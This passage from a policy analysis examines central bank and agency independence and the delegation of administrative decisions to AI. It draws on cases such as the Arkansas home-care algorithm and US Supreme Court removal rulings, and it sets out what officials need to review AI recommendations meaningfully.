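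Later studies covered more countries and used better methods but did not settle the question. In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010), Klomp and de Haan pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favoured striking results, but a link between independence and lower inflation remained after they corrected for this. In another 2010 paper, on more than 100 countries, they found no general link between legal independence and inflation. In *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), Garriga and Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence. The effect was larger in more democratic countries.

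In *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (2015), a study of 78 countries, Bodea and Hicks offer a plausible reason for that last result. In a democracy, opposition parties and a free press can expose a government that leans on its central bank. That makes interference riskier for the government, so people have more reason to believe the promise of independence. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from outsiders being able to watch the arrangement, and a hidden delegation would lack that part.

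Turkey's central bank was independent in law but had little independence in practice. President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, removed three of its governors between 2019 and 2021, the last of them two days after a large rate increase. The bank then cut rates while prices were rising, and annual inflation passed 80% in 2022. Energy prices and a falling currency contributed to the inflation, but the currency fell partly because of the rate cuts.

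Central bank independence does not guarantee low inflation. In 2022 inflation reached 9.1% in the United States and 10.6% in the euro area, under two of the most independent central banks in the world. The evidence as a whole suggests that independence probably lowers inflation somewhat, provided that politicians respect it in practice.

Outside finance, *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity in Developing Economies* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006) covers 28 countries from 1980 to 2001. Cubbin and Stern recorded whether each country had a regulatory law, whether the regulator was separate from the ministry, whether licence fees funded it, and whether it could pay staff more than civil service rates. Countries with such arrangements built more generating capacity per person, even after Cubbin and Stern allowed for privatisation, competition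 and fixed differences between countries. The benefit grew for at least ten years, which suggests that investors waited to see how the regulator behaved. A promise to investors about electricity prices poses the same commitment problem as a promise of low taxes on new factories, so the result may not apply to bodies that make no long-term promises, such as an office that assesses benefit claims.

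### Trust in the European Central Bank and support for experts

An institution can get good results without public acceptance, so trust has to be measured separately. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asks people whether they tend to trust the European Central Bank. Before the 2008 financial crisis, about half of respondents in the euro area said they did. By 2013 and 2014, after a debt crisis that pushed unemployment above 25% in Greece and Spain, about a third did.

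In *Crisis and Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank* (2014), Roth, Gros and Nowak-Lehmann tracked trust in the ECB across the euro area from 1999 to 2012 and linked its decline mainly to rising unemployment. The bank's legal independence and its duty to report to the European Parliament did not change as trust fell. People seem to have judged the bank largely by economic results, including some it did not control.

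*Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker, 2020) argues that legitimacy holds an institution together when its policy fails, and that relying on good results alone would be foolhardy because every public body fails sometimes. The fall in trust in the ECB looks awkward for this argument, but it is weaker evidence against the ECB's authority than it first appears. The survey question about trust measures something closer to satisfaction than to perceived legitimacy, and a person can distrust the ECB's management and still accept its right to set interest rates. More than 60% of people in the euro area went on supporting the single currency through the crisis, and no country left it.

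Polls about experts in general have a similar weakness. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries about a system in which experts, not elected officials, make decisions according to what they think is best for the country. In the median country, 49% called it a good way to govern and 46% called it a bad one, while 78% called representative democracy good. In Pew's 2023 survey of 24 countries, the figures were 58% for experts and 77% for representative democracy. Pew asked about each system separately, so respondents could approve of both, and many must have done so. The two surveys covered different countries, so the higher figure for experts doesn't by itself show that support grew.

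The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse tried to explain this kind of support in *Stealth Democracy* (2002). About three in ten Americans told them that government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that many people have little wish to take part in politics and mostly want decision-makers who aren't out for themselves. This gives little support to quiet delegation, because the respondents took the experts' independence for granted, and people can hardly judge whether a decision-maker is self-serving without knowing who it is.

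The evidence that openness makes an insulated body more acceptable is less clear than advocates of openness tend to assume. *Transparency and Trust* (Horváth and Katuščáková 2016) used European survey data to compare trust in the ECB with the bank's transparency. Greater transparency was associated with more trust up to a point, and with less trust beyond it. The ECB became more open gradually, while much else in the European economy was changing, so the turning point may be coincidental. The result is still a reason to doubt that publishing more will always increase trust.

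There is even less evidence on formal accountability, such as regular hearings before a parliament. Van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, lists six issues that scholars do not sufficiently understand, including how effective accountability mechanisms are and how insulation affects a central bank's effectiveness. These gaps are surprising for an arrangement that so many countries have adopted; at least 78 national constitutions now mention the central bank's status.

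### Germany's challenge to the ECB

Courts can also decide whether an insulated body has stayed within its mandate, but this is hard when the mandate is vague, as most central banks' mandates are. Van 't Klooster notes that only the Bank of England, among the major central banks, receives a precise target from the finance ministry.

The sharpest conflict over such a mandate began after the ECB started buying bonds on the market on a large scale in March 2015. The European treaties give the bank power over monetary policy but leave general economic policy mainly to the member states. A group of German citizens complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the purchases went beyond monetary policy into economic policy. The German judges first asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which found the programme lawful in December 2018.

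On May 5, 2020, the German court voted seven to one not to follow that ruling. It objected mainly that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the benefit of buying government bonds against the side effects. The purchases lower interest rates, which helps to raise inflation towards the target, but they also hurt savers, raise house prices and make it easier for governments to borrow. The judges did not find that the purchases amounted to illegal financing of governments. They gave the ECB three months to show that the programme was proportionate, and said that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would otherwise have to stop taking part.

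The ECB could not easily obey a national court, because the treaties forbid it to take instructions from member states. As a workaround, the ECB's governing council discussed the programme's side effects at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. The ECB also let the Bundesbank pass documents, some confidential, to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The European Commission started legal proceedings against Germany in 2021 for defying the Court of Justice, and closed them later that year after Germany promised to respect EU law.

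The ruling changed almost nothing about the policy, but it did lead to a fuller explanation, five years after the programme began. Critics reasonably warned that courts in other member states might copy the German judges, each demanding its own reasons from a bank that serves them all. A duty to give reasons seems sensible, but a court with jurisdiction over the whole euro area would be better placed to enforce it.

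The complainants could bring the case only because the ECB had announced its purchases and published the amounts. Even then, part of the explanation went to legislators rather than the public. A claimant who doesn't know that an AI system decided her claim has no comparable information to take to court.

### The US ruling against independent agencies

In the United States, the dispute extends to whether Congress may insulate most agencies at all. Congress had long relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let it protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

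In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in federal court, under some 80 statutes. The majority also overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

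Chief Justice Roberts's argument is partly about accountability. He drew on James Madison, who described a chain in which the lowest officers depend on those above them, all of them on the president, and the president on the community. A commissioner whom the president can't dismiss breaks the chain, and voters no longer know whom to blame. Roberts also doubted that insulation produces neutral expertise, because he thought an agency protected from the president often just becomes more obedient to Congress.

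He is right that protecting officials from dismissal weakens their link to the president. But restoring that link gives voters little control over particular decisions. A voter who dislikes how the FTC handled a merger gets one vote every four years, on the president's whole record, and will probably base it on something else. A president may also want to use a merger decision to help a friend or punish an enemy, and the power to fire officials at will makes that easier.

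Justice Sotomayor's dissent attacked the history, pointing out that the Constitution has no general provision on removal and that the practice of creating independent agencies went back to 1887. Slaughter had proposed that courts uphold any reasonable protection from removal. Roberts replied that Congress could then take most of the government away from the president, including the environment and health departments. That is a serious objection, though courts apply equally vague tests in many other areas of law.

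The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections, and the president can now probably remove their members at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress could respond by taking powers back, though Justice Gorsuch observed that it might need a veto-proof majority. It could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts.

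The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for how agencies carry out their functions. A rule requiring agencies to disclose their use of AI would be such a procedure. Congress therefore seems to be able to require agencies to disclose what they delegate, even where it can no longer insulate the people who receive the delegated power.

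### Where the Federal Reserve stands

The Court reached the opposite result in the Federal Reserve's case, which it decided the same day. In August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency had publicly accused Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, of mortgage fraud. Days later Trump announced that he had fired her. No president had fired a governor before in the Fed's 111 years. Cook denies the accusation, which concerns events in 2021, before she joined the board.

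In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not given her notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. She was entitled to both because a governor has a fixed 14-year term and the president may remove her only "for cause". But the majority also stated that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional.

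Roberts based this on events long before Montagu Norman's campaign for central bank independence in the 1920s. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Roberts wrote that Congress then realised it would have to "tie its own hands", and in 1781 it turned to a bank whose directors answered to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton made a similar case in 1790 for what became the First Bank of the United States, which he wanted under private direction so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". This history strongly supports the theory of credible commitment.

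But the same history shows that an insulated bank can lose public support. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, which Congress chartered in 1816. Andrew Jackson attacked it as a tool of the rich, vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and then easily won re-election. The United States had no central bank for most of the next 80 years, and Roberts attributes a series of financial panics largely to Jackson's campaign against the bank.

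Critics on both sides of the removal question find the Fed's exception hard to explain. When the majority set the Fed apart from other agencies in an unsigned order in May 2025, Justice Kagan objected that its independence rests on the same constitutional foundations as theirs, as Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reported. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that the majority's theory of presidential power would seem to cover the Fed, and that Roberts confirmed the exception without extensive reasoning. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026) argues that both rulings rest on historical inaccuracies.

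The exception is weakest for the Fed's work outside monetary policy. The Fed supervises banks, and Tucker describes central banks in that role as effectively lawmakers, like other regulators. A bank capital rule looks much more like an FTC rule than an interest rate decision. Credible commitment would be a better reason to treat monetary policy differently, but it would not protect everything the Fed does, and it might also protect parts of other agencies.

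The Supreme Court majority left open what counts as "cause". It rejected both the government's claim that courts can't review the president's decision and Cook's claim that the bar is very high. Whether there is cause depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Courts must ask whether the misconduct makes her unfit or whether the president simply wants a more agreeable replacement. The majority also held that the "appearance of independence" matters as well as actual independence, because a governor who knows that any past mistake could get her removed will think about that when she votes.

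Trump has since tried again. In October 2026 he set up a committee of inquiry and ordered Cook to attend a White House hearing in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The committee's three members are his chief economic adviser and two other Trump appointees. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reported that the hearing was later moved to December 14.

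Cook has refused to appear at the White House hearing. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already taken, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has threatened to go ahead without her and to hold her absence against her. In mid-November she was still a governor, with a term that runs to 2038. The panel will recommend whether there is cause to fire her. If Trump then fires her, the courts will probably have to decide whether a central banker can be removed for alleged false statements on a mortgage application made before she took office.

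## Whether the case for expert bodies extends to AI systems

Legislatures delegate to central banks and regulators largely because of the people who work there. Those people know things that legislators don't, and they can respond to facts that the drafters of a law did not foresee. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies undermine this justification when they hand their work to software. The argument has three steps:

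1. Legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can use flexible judgement.
2. Agencies that automate decisions often give up both.
3. Automation of this kind therefore weakens the case for agencies having the power at all.

Most legal critics of automation had asked how to restore particular safeguards, such as a hearing before a benefit stops. Calo and Citron, both American law professors, ask the more basic question of why Congress shouldn't hire the software company directly if software makes the decisions.

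### Why agencies have power

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, yet agencies write binding rules and judge cases under them. The Supreme Court has accepted this mainly for practical reasons. In 1989 it held that Congress "simply cannot do its job" unless it can delegate under broad instructions. For similar reasons, courts used to defer to agencies' reading of unclear statutes. Judicial support for agencies has weakened since Calo and Citron wrote. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the Court withdrew this deference in 2024 and in 2026 let the president fire FTC commissioners at will.

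Expertise also explains only part of what agencies do. Tucker argued of central banks that expertise is a reason to ask experts for advice, not to let them decide. And an office that handles 100,000 disability claims a year has its power partly because no legislature could read 100,000 files. Software handles that volume better than any office. The starting point of the argument is therefore most convincing for work that requires judging a particular person's circumstances, such as how many hours of help she needs to wash, eat and take her medicine.

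### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Calo and Citron's main evidence comes from this kind of work. Arkansas pays for home care for physically disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before 2016, a nurse interviewed each person, filled in a 286-question survey and determined the hours of care, up to 56 a week. That year the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm from InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition. The algorithm sorted people into 23 categories, and a software vendor's program converted each person's category into weekly hours. Officials said that computers would be cheaper than nurses and would not show favouritism.

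The people who sued had lost 43% of their hours of care on average. The system recorded an amputee as having no foot problems because he had no foot. Someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia got the same number of hours as someone with quadriplegia alone. Some severely disabled people spent hours at a time without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, worked out what was going wrong by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. In court he had the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, work through the case of a plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. Fries found that the system had made a mistake, and the state's lawyer admitted it. Fries accepted that there were probably others, but he could not offer a systematic way to find them.

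A federal judge barred the department from automating these decisions until it could explain them. A state judge later ordered it to stop using the algorithm because the department had not told the public, when consulting on its new rules, that an automated system would replace human decision-makers. The department tried to avoid this order with an "emergency" rule, and the judge held it in contempt.

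The case is good evidence that this department gave up expertise and judgement. It had nurses who could see that a person with dementia needs more help, and it replaced them with a system that its own officials could not explain. The case is weaker evidence about automation in general, and weaker still about AI. The algorithm was a fixed set of rules, which took up 17 pages of code in a 2009 version. Its faults also had separate causes. Leaving out dementia was a design choice, the error in Jacobs's case was an accident that a careful check would have caught, and the department itself decided that nurses could no longer correct the result.

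Calo and Citron concede that lawsuits tend to expose the worst systems, but add that these may be the visible part of a larger problem. They also accept that officials could become experts in the software they use, but two decades of evidence make them doubt it. Another of their cases suggests why. Idaho's health agency built its own tool for setting home-care budgets, so a vendor's secrecy does not explain its ignorance. More than 18% of the records it used contained incomplete or unbelievable information. The agency knew that up to 15% of recipients would get too little money, but it never checked how many did.

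### Coglianese's reply on expertise

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, takes nearly the opposite view, that responsible automation could fulfil the aims of administrative law better than human officials do. As an example of added expertise, he cites the US Veterans Administration, which adopted an algorithm because it predicted which veterans were at high risk of suicide better than experienced psychiatrists did. If the aim of delegation is to get expert decisions, an agency gives up expertise when it refuses a more accurate tool.

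He also points out that human judgement can be very uneven. Among the 15 most active disability judges in one Social Security Administration office, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Unless the judges' cases differed enormously, the outcome for many claimants depended on which judge they got. The nurses Calo and Citron describe look better than the algorithm that replaced them, but they may also have disagreed with one another.

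Coglianese doesn't think officials need to know how a system reaches each result. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that her thermometer is accurate, not explain how it works. Before relying on an algorithm, an agency could show that it is accurate by running it alongside officials on a random sample of cases and having a panel of experts study the cases where the two disagree.

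Such a test, even on 200 cases, would have shown Arkansas that the algorithm gave many people far fewer hours than the nurses did. But it would not have settled who was right, because the department could have replied that the nurses were too generous. Temperature exists independently of the thermometer, and a suicide prediction eventually turns out true or false, but there is no comparable way to measure how many hours of care a person ought to get. Consistency doesn't solve this, since the Arkansas algorithm was presumably very consistent about amputees. Coglianese's reply therefore works well for predictions that later events can check, but less well for decisions about what people deserve or need, which the panel of experts mostly has to judge.

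### Coglianese's reply on democratic control

The other half of the reply is that an algorithm would follow instructions more reliably than officials do. An agency with thousands of officials always has some who are lazy, biased or corrupt, while an algorithm has no career or private interests. An algorithm also needs a goal that someone has "precisely specified in mathematical terms", so Coglianese expects automation to push legislators towards clearer statutes. He and David Lehr had argued earlier that such a goal satisfies the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

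Calo and Citron answer that this confuses a legal test with the reasons behind it. Courts developed the test for delegations to people with expertise and discretion, so passing it can't show that it is acceptable to hand the power on to something that lacks both. They also doubt that giving software a quantity to maximise is like giving officials an instruction.

The disability example supports their doubt. Suppose the statute grants a benefit to anyone whose condition prevents them from working. A designer could train a system to agree with past officers as often as possible, to minimise successful appeals, or to predict who will be out of work in two years. Each goal is mathematically precise and would lead to somewhat different people receiving the benefit. The statute doesn't specify which goal to use, so the precision comes from the designer. Coglianese acknowledges this by making his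 claim conditional on designers being accountable to the public and faithful to the legislation. That condition is easier to meet if legislators can see which goal the designer picked.

### What newer systems change

Calo, Citron and Coglianese all wrote before agencies had large language models. These models can read a nurse's notes, so they could easily take account of dementia or a missing foot, and they can respond to facts that nobody listed in advance. They are also far more capable in general than earlier systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that major breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced AI company insiders that superintelligence is imminent. The claim that automation necessarily gives up expertise and flexibility is therefore much harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2021.

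A system's skill at mathematics doesn't show that it weighs evidence of chronic pain well. An agency can find out whether it does only by running the kind of parallel test that Coglianese describes on the agency's own claims. Able systems can still fail at office work that seems easy, as in the Home Office pilot, where staff threw out 9% of the asylum summaries.

Newer systems strengthen Coglianese's argument about expertise but weaken his argument about democratic control, because people who use a language model don't have to specify a goal mathematically. The DOGE staff who put humanities grants through ChatGPT asked it a question in ordinary English, without agreeing on a precise definition of what they were looking for. An AI company had set the model's mathematical goals during training, without humanities grants in mind.

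Part of Calo and Citron's argument holds even if the system is very capable, because they care about whether the *agency* has expertise, and an official who signs whatever the system recommends has none of his own. That makes their question about why Congress needs the agency at all more pressing. The best answer is probably that someone has to choose the system's goal, test its work, notice when circumstances change and answer for the results. Those jobs also take expertise, though of a different kind from a nurse's. An agency that automates its decisions has a reasonable claim to its authority if it keeps enough staff to do these jobs, but a poor one if it automates in order to do without such staff.

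### Tucker's conditions applied to a disability office

Tucker wrote his seven conditions for bodies that the law shields from politicians, whereas a minister can switch off an AI system at any time. The conditions are still useful here because they describe when a legislature can safely delegate a decision. The table applies them to two versions of the woman's disability claim, authorised automation and the undeclared signature.

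| Tucker's condition | A statute openly lets the system decide | The system decides behind an officer's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Partly: it can define disability, and could set the cut-off score too | No: legislators can't set a cut-off they don't know exists |
| The goal concerns a major social cost, and preferences are stable | Partly: wrongful refusals do great harm, but parties disagree about generosity | The same |
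| Governments have trouble committing to a policy | Slightly: a minister short of money may be tempted to tighten the test | The same, but a secret arrangement can't reassure anyone |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge their use | Yes, if the agency tests the system and publishes the results | No: outsiders don't know there is a system to judge |
| The body makes no big choices about distribution or values | Only if the legislature sets the cut-off | No: whoever sets the cut-off makes such a choice |
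| Committees can oversee the work and review the arrangement | Yes, if they get enough information | They can question the officers, but can't review an arrangement they haven't heard of |
| Officials gain prestige from pursuing the goal | The system can't; the people who run it might | Officers get credit and blame for work they did not do |

Tucker also requires wide public debate before the delegation. Open authorisation makes that possible, and undisclosed delegation rules it out.

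One way to separate the effects of AI from those of secrecy is to imagine a room of private contractors in place of the AI system. They decide the claims, the officer signs, and nobody outside the agency knows. Legislators still can't set the goal, outside experts still can't judge the work, and committees still can't review the arrangement. Those failures come from secrecy. (Whether secrecy would be wrong even if it caused none of them is a separate question.)

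Some problems remain even when the AI system is open, and some of these have little to do with AI. A cut-off score would be just as political if clerks added up the points on paper, and people disagreed about how generous benefits should be before there were computers. These problems show that a disability office is a poor candidate for Tucker's kind of independence, whether people or AI systems decide the claims.

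Unlike one official's error, an error in an AI system can affect everyone at once. Suppose 50 officers each decide 2,000 claims a year and one of them habitually misreads evidence about pain. His mistake harms up to 2,000 people, and his colleagues' different results may expose it. A single system with the same fault would apply it to all 100,000 claims, with no other results for comparison. An agency could get some of the protection that Tucker's committees offer by sending a random sample of claims to human officers or to a second system from a different developer.

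The lack of prestige matters less than it seems, because software has no free time to gain by neglecting a file. But the people who choose and check the software might neglect their work, and they have a reputation to protect only if others know what they are responsible for.

### How secrecy makes officials harder to judge

An extension of Alesina and Tabellini's model, in which a bureaucrat works hard to look talented, gives rough numbers for this last point. Alesina and Tabellini did not consider AI, so the extension is only an illustration.

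In the original model a result is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Now suppose observers know that an official may use AI, but not when. For example, AI might improve the result by 2 in half of his cases and make no difference in the rest. Observers can allow for the average improvement of 1, but each result is then 1 too high or 1 too low as a guide to his own work. This adds a variance of 1. If it works like any other kind of luck, the share of a good result that observers credit to talent becomes

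$$\varphi = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sigma_{AI}^2} = \frac{1}{1+1+1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

where talent and ordinary luck also each have a variance of 1. Without the uncertainty about AI, the share is 1/2. With the same cost of effort as before, the bureaucrat's effort falls from 0.50 to 0.33. A politician in the same position would cut his effort from 0.28 to 0.23, so the bureaucrat still works harder, but by much less. If the added variance rises above about 4.3, the politician works harder.

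In this model, the harm comes from observers not knowing when an official had help. If the agency discloses which cases involved AI, and observers know roughly how much it helps, they can subtract the help and the share returns to 1/2. Using AI openly in every case might even make officials easier to judge. If it halved the variance of luck by making results more regular, the share would rise to 2/3.

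If the use of AI is completely secret, the official's reason to work hard doesn't change, because observers who don't suspect it still credit half of every good result to his talent. But when AI improves a result by 2, their estimate of his talent rises by 1, and the agency may promote him for the software's work. The model also leaves out the temptation to let the software replace his effort.

### German and French limits on automated decisions

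Germany's general rule on open authorisation is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. It allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion about what to do nor a margin of assessment in applying the law. Registering a car can qualify, because an applicant either meets the requirements or doesn't, but deciding which of several neighbourhoods gets a youth centre can't, because that involves discretion.

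The rule largely avoids Calo and Citron's objection because it allows full automation only where the authority has no discretion. Its requirement of legal authorisation is weaker than it sounds, since a government regulation can satisfy it without parliament voting on each system. The woman's disability claim would fall under a separate, looser rule in Germany's social code, which lets an authority fully automate a benefit decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A disputed medical report would presumably be such a reason, but a person or a program would first have to detect the dispute.

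France allows more and attaches other conditions. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed the administration to base more decisions about individuals solely on algorithms. The person affected must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as health data, and this condition alone would prevent it from deciding the woman's claim. The official responsible must understand the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can follow, how it handled their case.

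The Council concluded from this last condition that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the responsible official's control and approval. This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, though people often describe it as one. A system that learned from past cases and then stays fixed until officials approve an update does not revise its own rules. For a large language model, the duty to explain is probably the bigger obstacle. The model can easily produce a readable explanation, but an official can't be sure that the explanation describes how the model reached the result. The Arkansas algorithm never revised itself, but it would also have failed the French test because nobody in the department could explain it.

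The Council also ruled out sole reliance on an algorithm when the authority can't disclose how it works without breaching a protected secret. That rule would have covered Idaho's tool, whose workings the agency withheld as a trade secret. American courts have had to reach similar results case by case. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas found that Houston's schools had violated teachers' right to due process because they could not check the secret algorithm that scored their work. He thought the remedy was to overturn the policy without making the vendor disclose its secrets.

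Both countries' limits apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone. If an officer signs each decision, the agency can claim that the limits don't apply, even if the officer spends only two minutes on each file.

### Proposals for American law

Coglianese thinks that US administrative law needs little change, because courts already accept complex instruments and models if the agency shows that they work. His main addition is that courts could define a right to human empathy, so that a claimant can talk to someone who listens even if software decides. He suggests that they should not recognise a right to a human decision, since that would preserve human error and bias along with human contact. A right to empathy is attractive when the claimant knows that software is deciding. In the undeclared signature case, however, a sympathetic conversation with an officer who can't alter the result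 could make the deception worse.

Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, expects less from courts and legislatures. He argues that outside reforms have repeatedly failed to make agencies' decisions more accurate and consistent, and that agencies' own rules and quality checks have often done better. He would rely more on such rules, including rules on how officials work with a system's output. It is legally difficult to determine whether an algorithm that binds officials is internal guidance, which an agency can change without consulting anyone, or a rule that needs public notice and comment. In the disability office, a cut-off score that officers must follow looks much more like a rule, and the Arkansas department had a similar problem.

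Caputo offers the most detailed plan. He describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which government needs expertise to handle complicated problems but becomes harder to oversee as it gains it. AI might ease the trap, he argues, because legislators and courts could use it to question a long technical record that they would never have time to read. He proposes three changes to the law:

- **A Model and System Dossier.** For each AI system it relies on, an agency would record what the system does, how it performed in tests, who is responsible for it, and whether officials actually use their power to overrule it.
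- **A trigger for material changes.** An agency that alters a system enough to change its results, its reasoning or its effects on particular groups would have to give notice and explain the change.
- **Deference to audit.** Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision is reasonable if the agency had met set standards for testing and independent checks. Challengers could still win by finding specific flaws.

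Raising the disability cut-off from 40 to 45 shows how the trigger would work. Recommended refusals rise by 12.5%, which would surely count as material. Caputo is less clear about what should follow, saying in one place that notice and an explanation would be enough, and in another that changing the standard in practice amends the rule and so requires the full existing process. The full process seems right here, since 5,000 more people would face a recommended refusal.

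Deference to audit rewards agencies for testing, which is better than rewarding them for writing persuasive reasons afterwards. It also relies entirely on the auditors. Caputo wants the auditing done by a combination of units inside agencies, outside bodies such as GAO, and a central reviewer for the most important systems, and he admits that the outside bodies would need more technical staff.

His plan works best for systems that an agency admits to using. An officer who pastes a medical report into a chatbot creates no dossier for a court to examine. The promise of easier court review might persuade some agencies to disclose their systems, but only if agencies that don't disclose run a real risk of being found out.

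Some decisions may also be unsuitable for AI however well the agency documents them. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Caputo draws on the rule that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates questions of major importance. He suggests that people should design the rules for matters such as autonomous weapons, or at least closely supervise any AI that designs them. By the same reasoning, a legislature could let an AI system apply a disability test but set the cut-off itself.

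### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar point, though neither named Anthropic.

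Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that greater efficiency or security would never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published.

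The dispute is partly about tone, since everyone involved says people should stay in control and all their companies sell automation. Those who favour handing over some decisions often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should prefer them once statistics show they are safer. That argument depends on an agreed measure of success, such as fewer road deaths, and there is no such agreement about where to set the cut-off for a disability benefit.

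Amodei's defence depends on a distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sensible for those examples but hard to apply inside a government. Assessing a single disability claim is a task, but an agency that automates one task at a time can end up with AI assessing all 100,000 claims using a cut-off that no legislator chose, which comes close to governing.

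## When the human decision-maker is only nominal

Agencies that use AI to process claims usually point out that an official still makes each decision. In the disability office, an officer approves and signs every refusal. Whether he really decides depends largely on his working conditions, most of which outsiders could check without knowing what he was thinking.

### What an official needs for a real review

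Human review "must be more than a token gesture", according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths. It should also be timely, meaningful and competent. Those words are easy to agree with and hard to measure, so it helps to list what the official must have:

- time to read the evidence
- the evidence itself, and not only the system's account of it
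- the competence to judge it
- the authority to reach a different result
- no penalty for using that authority

At 200 files a day, the disability officer has 135 seconds for each. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, he can read 540 words, or about one page, if he does nothing else. If the claim form and medical reports come to ten pages, he can't have read them all, however conscientious he is, and training or a better screen wouldn't change that. With half an hour, he could read all ten pages and still have about nine minutes to think.

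Reviewers need the underlying evidence as well as time, because a caseworker who sees only an AI summary can't notice what it left out. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a set of interviews about AI in the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she found that it "called out something completely different". Without her check, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. She presumably knew the case and could compare the summary with what she knew.

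Competence includes knowing how the system can go wrong. Avola is a program that helps caseworkers assess benefit claims. One public algorithm register describes it as a support tool that leaves the caseworker the "final say". *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) points out that this safeguard works only if the caseworker recognises the program's errors. She may not look for errors if she thinks the program simply "implements the law".

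The Arkansas nurses had the time, evidence and competence to correct the hours the algorithm assigned, but the state had taken away their authority to do so. Other agencies let staff overrule the system but make it time-consuming. Suppose the disability officer can agree with a recommendation in one click but must spend ten minutes writing a justification to disagree. Each disagreement then takes the time he would need for more than four other files, so he will look slow to a manager who counts files.

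The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

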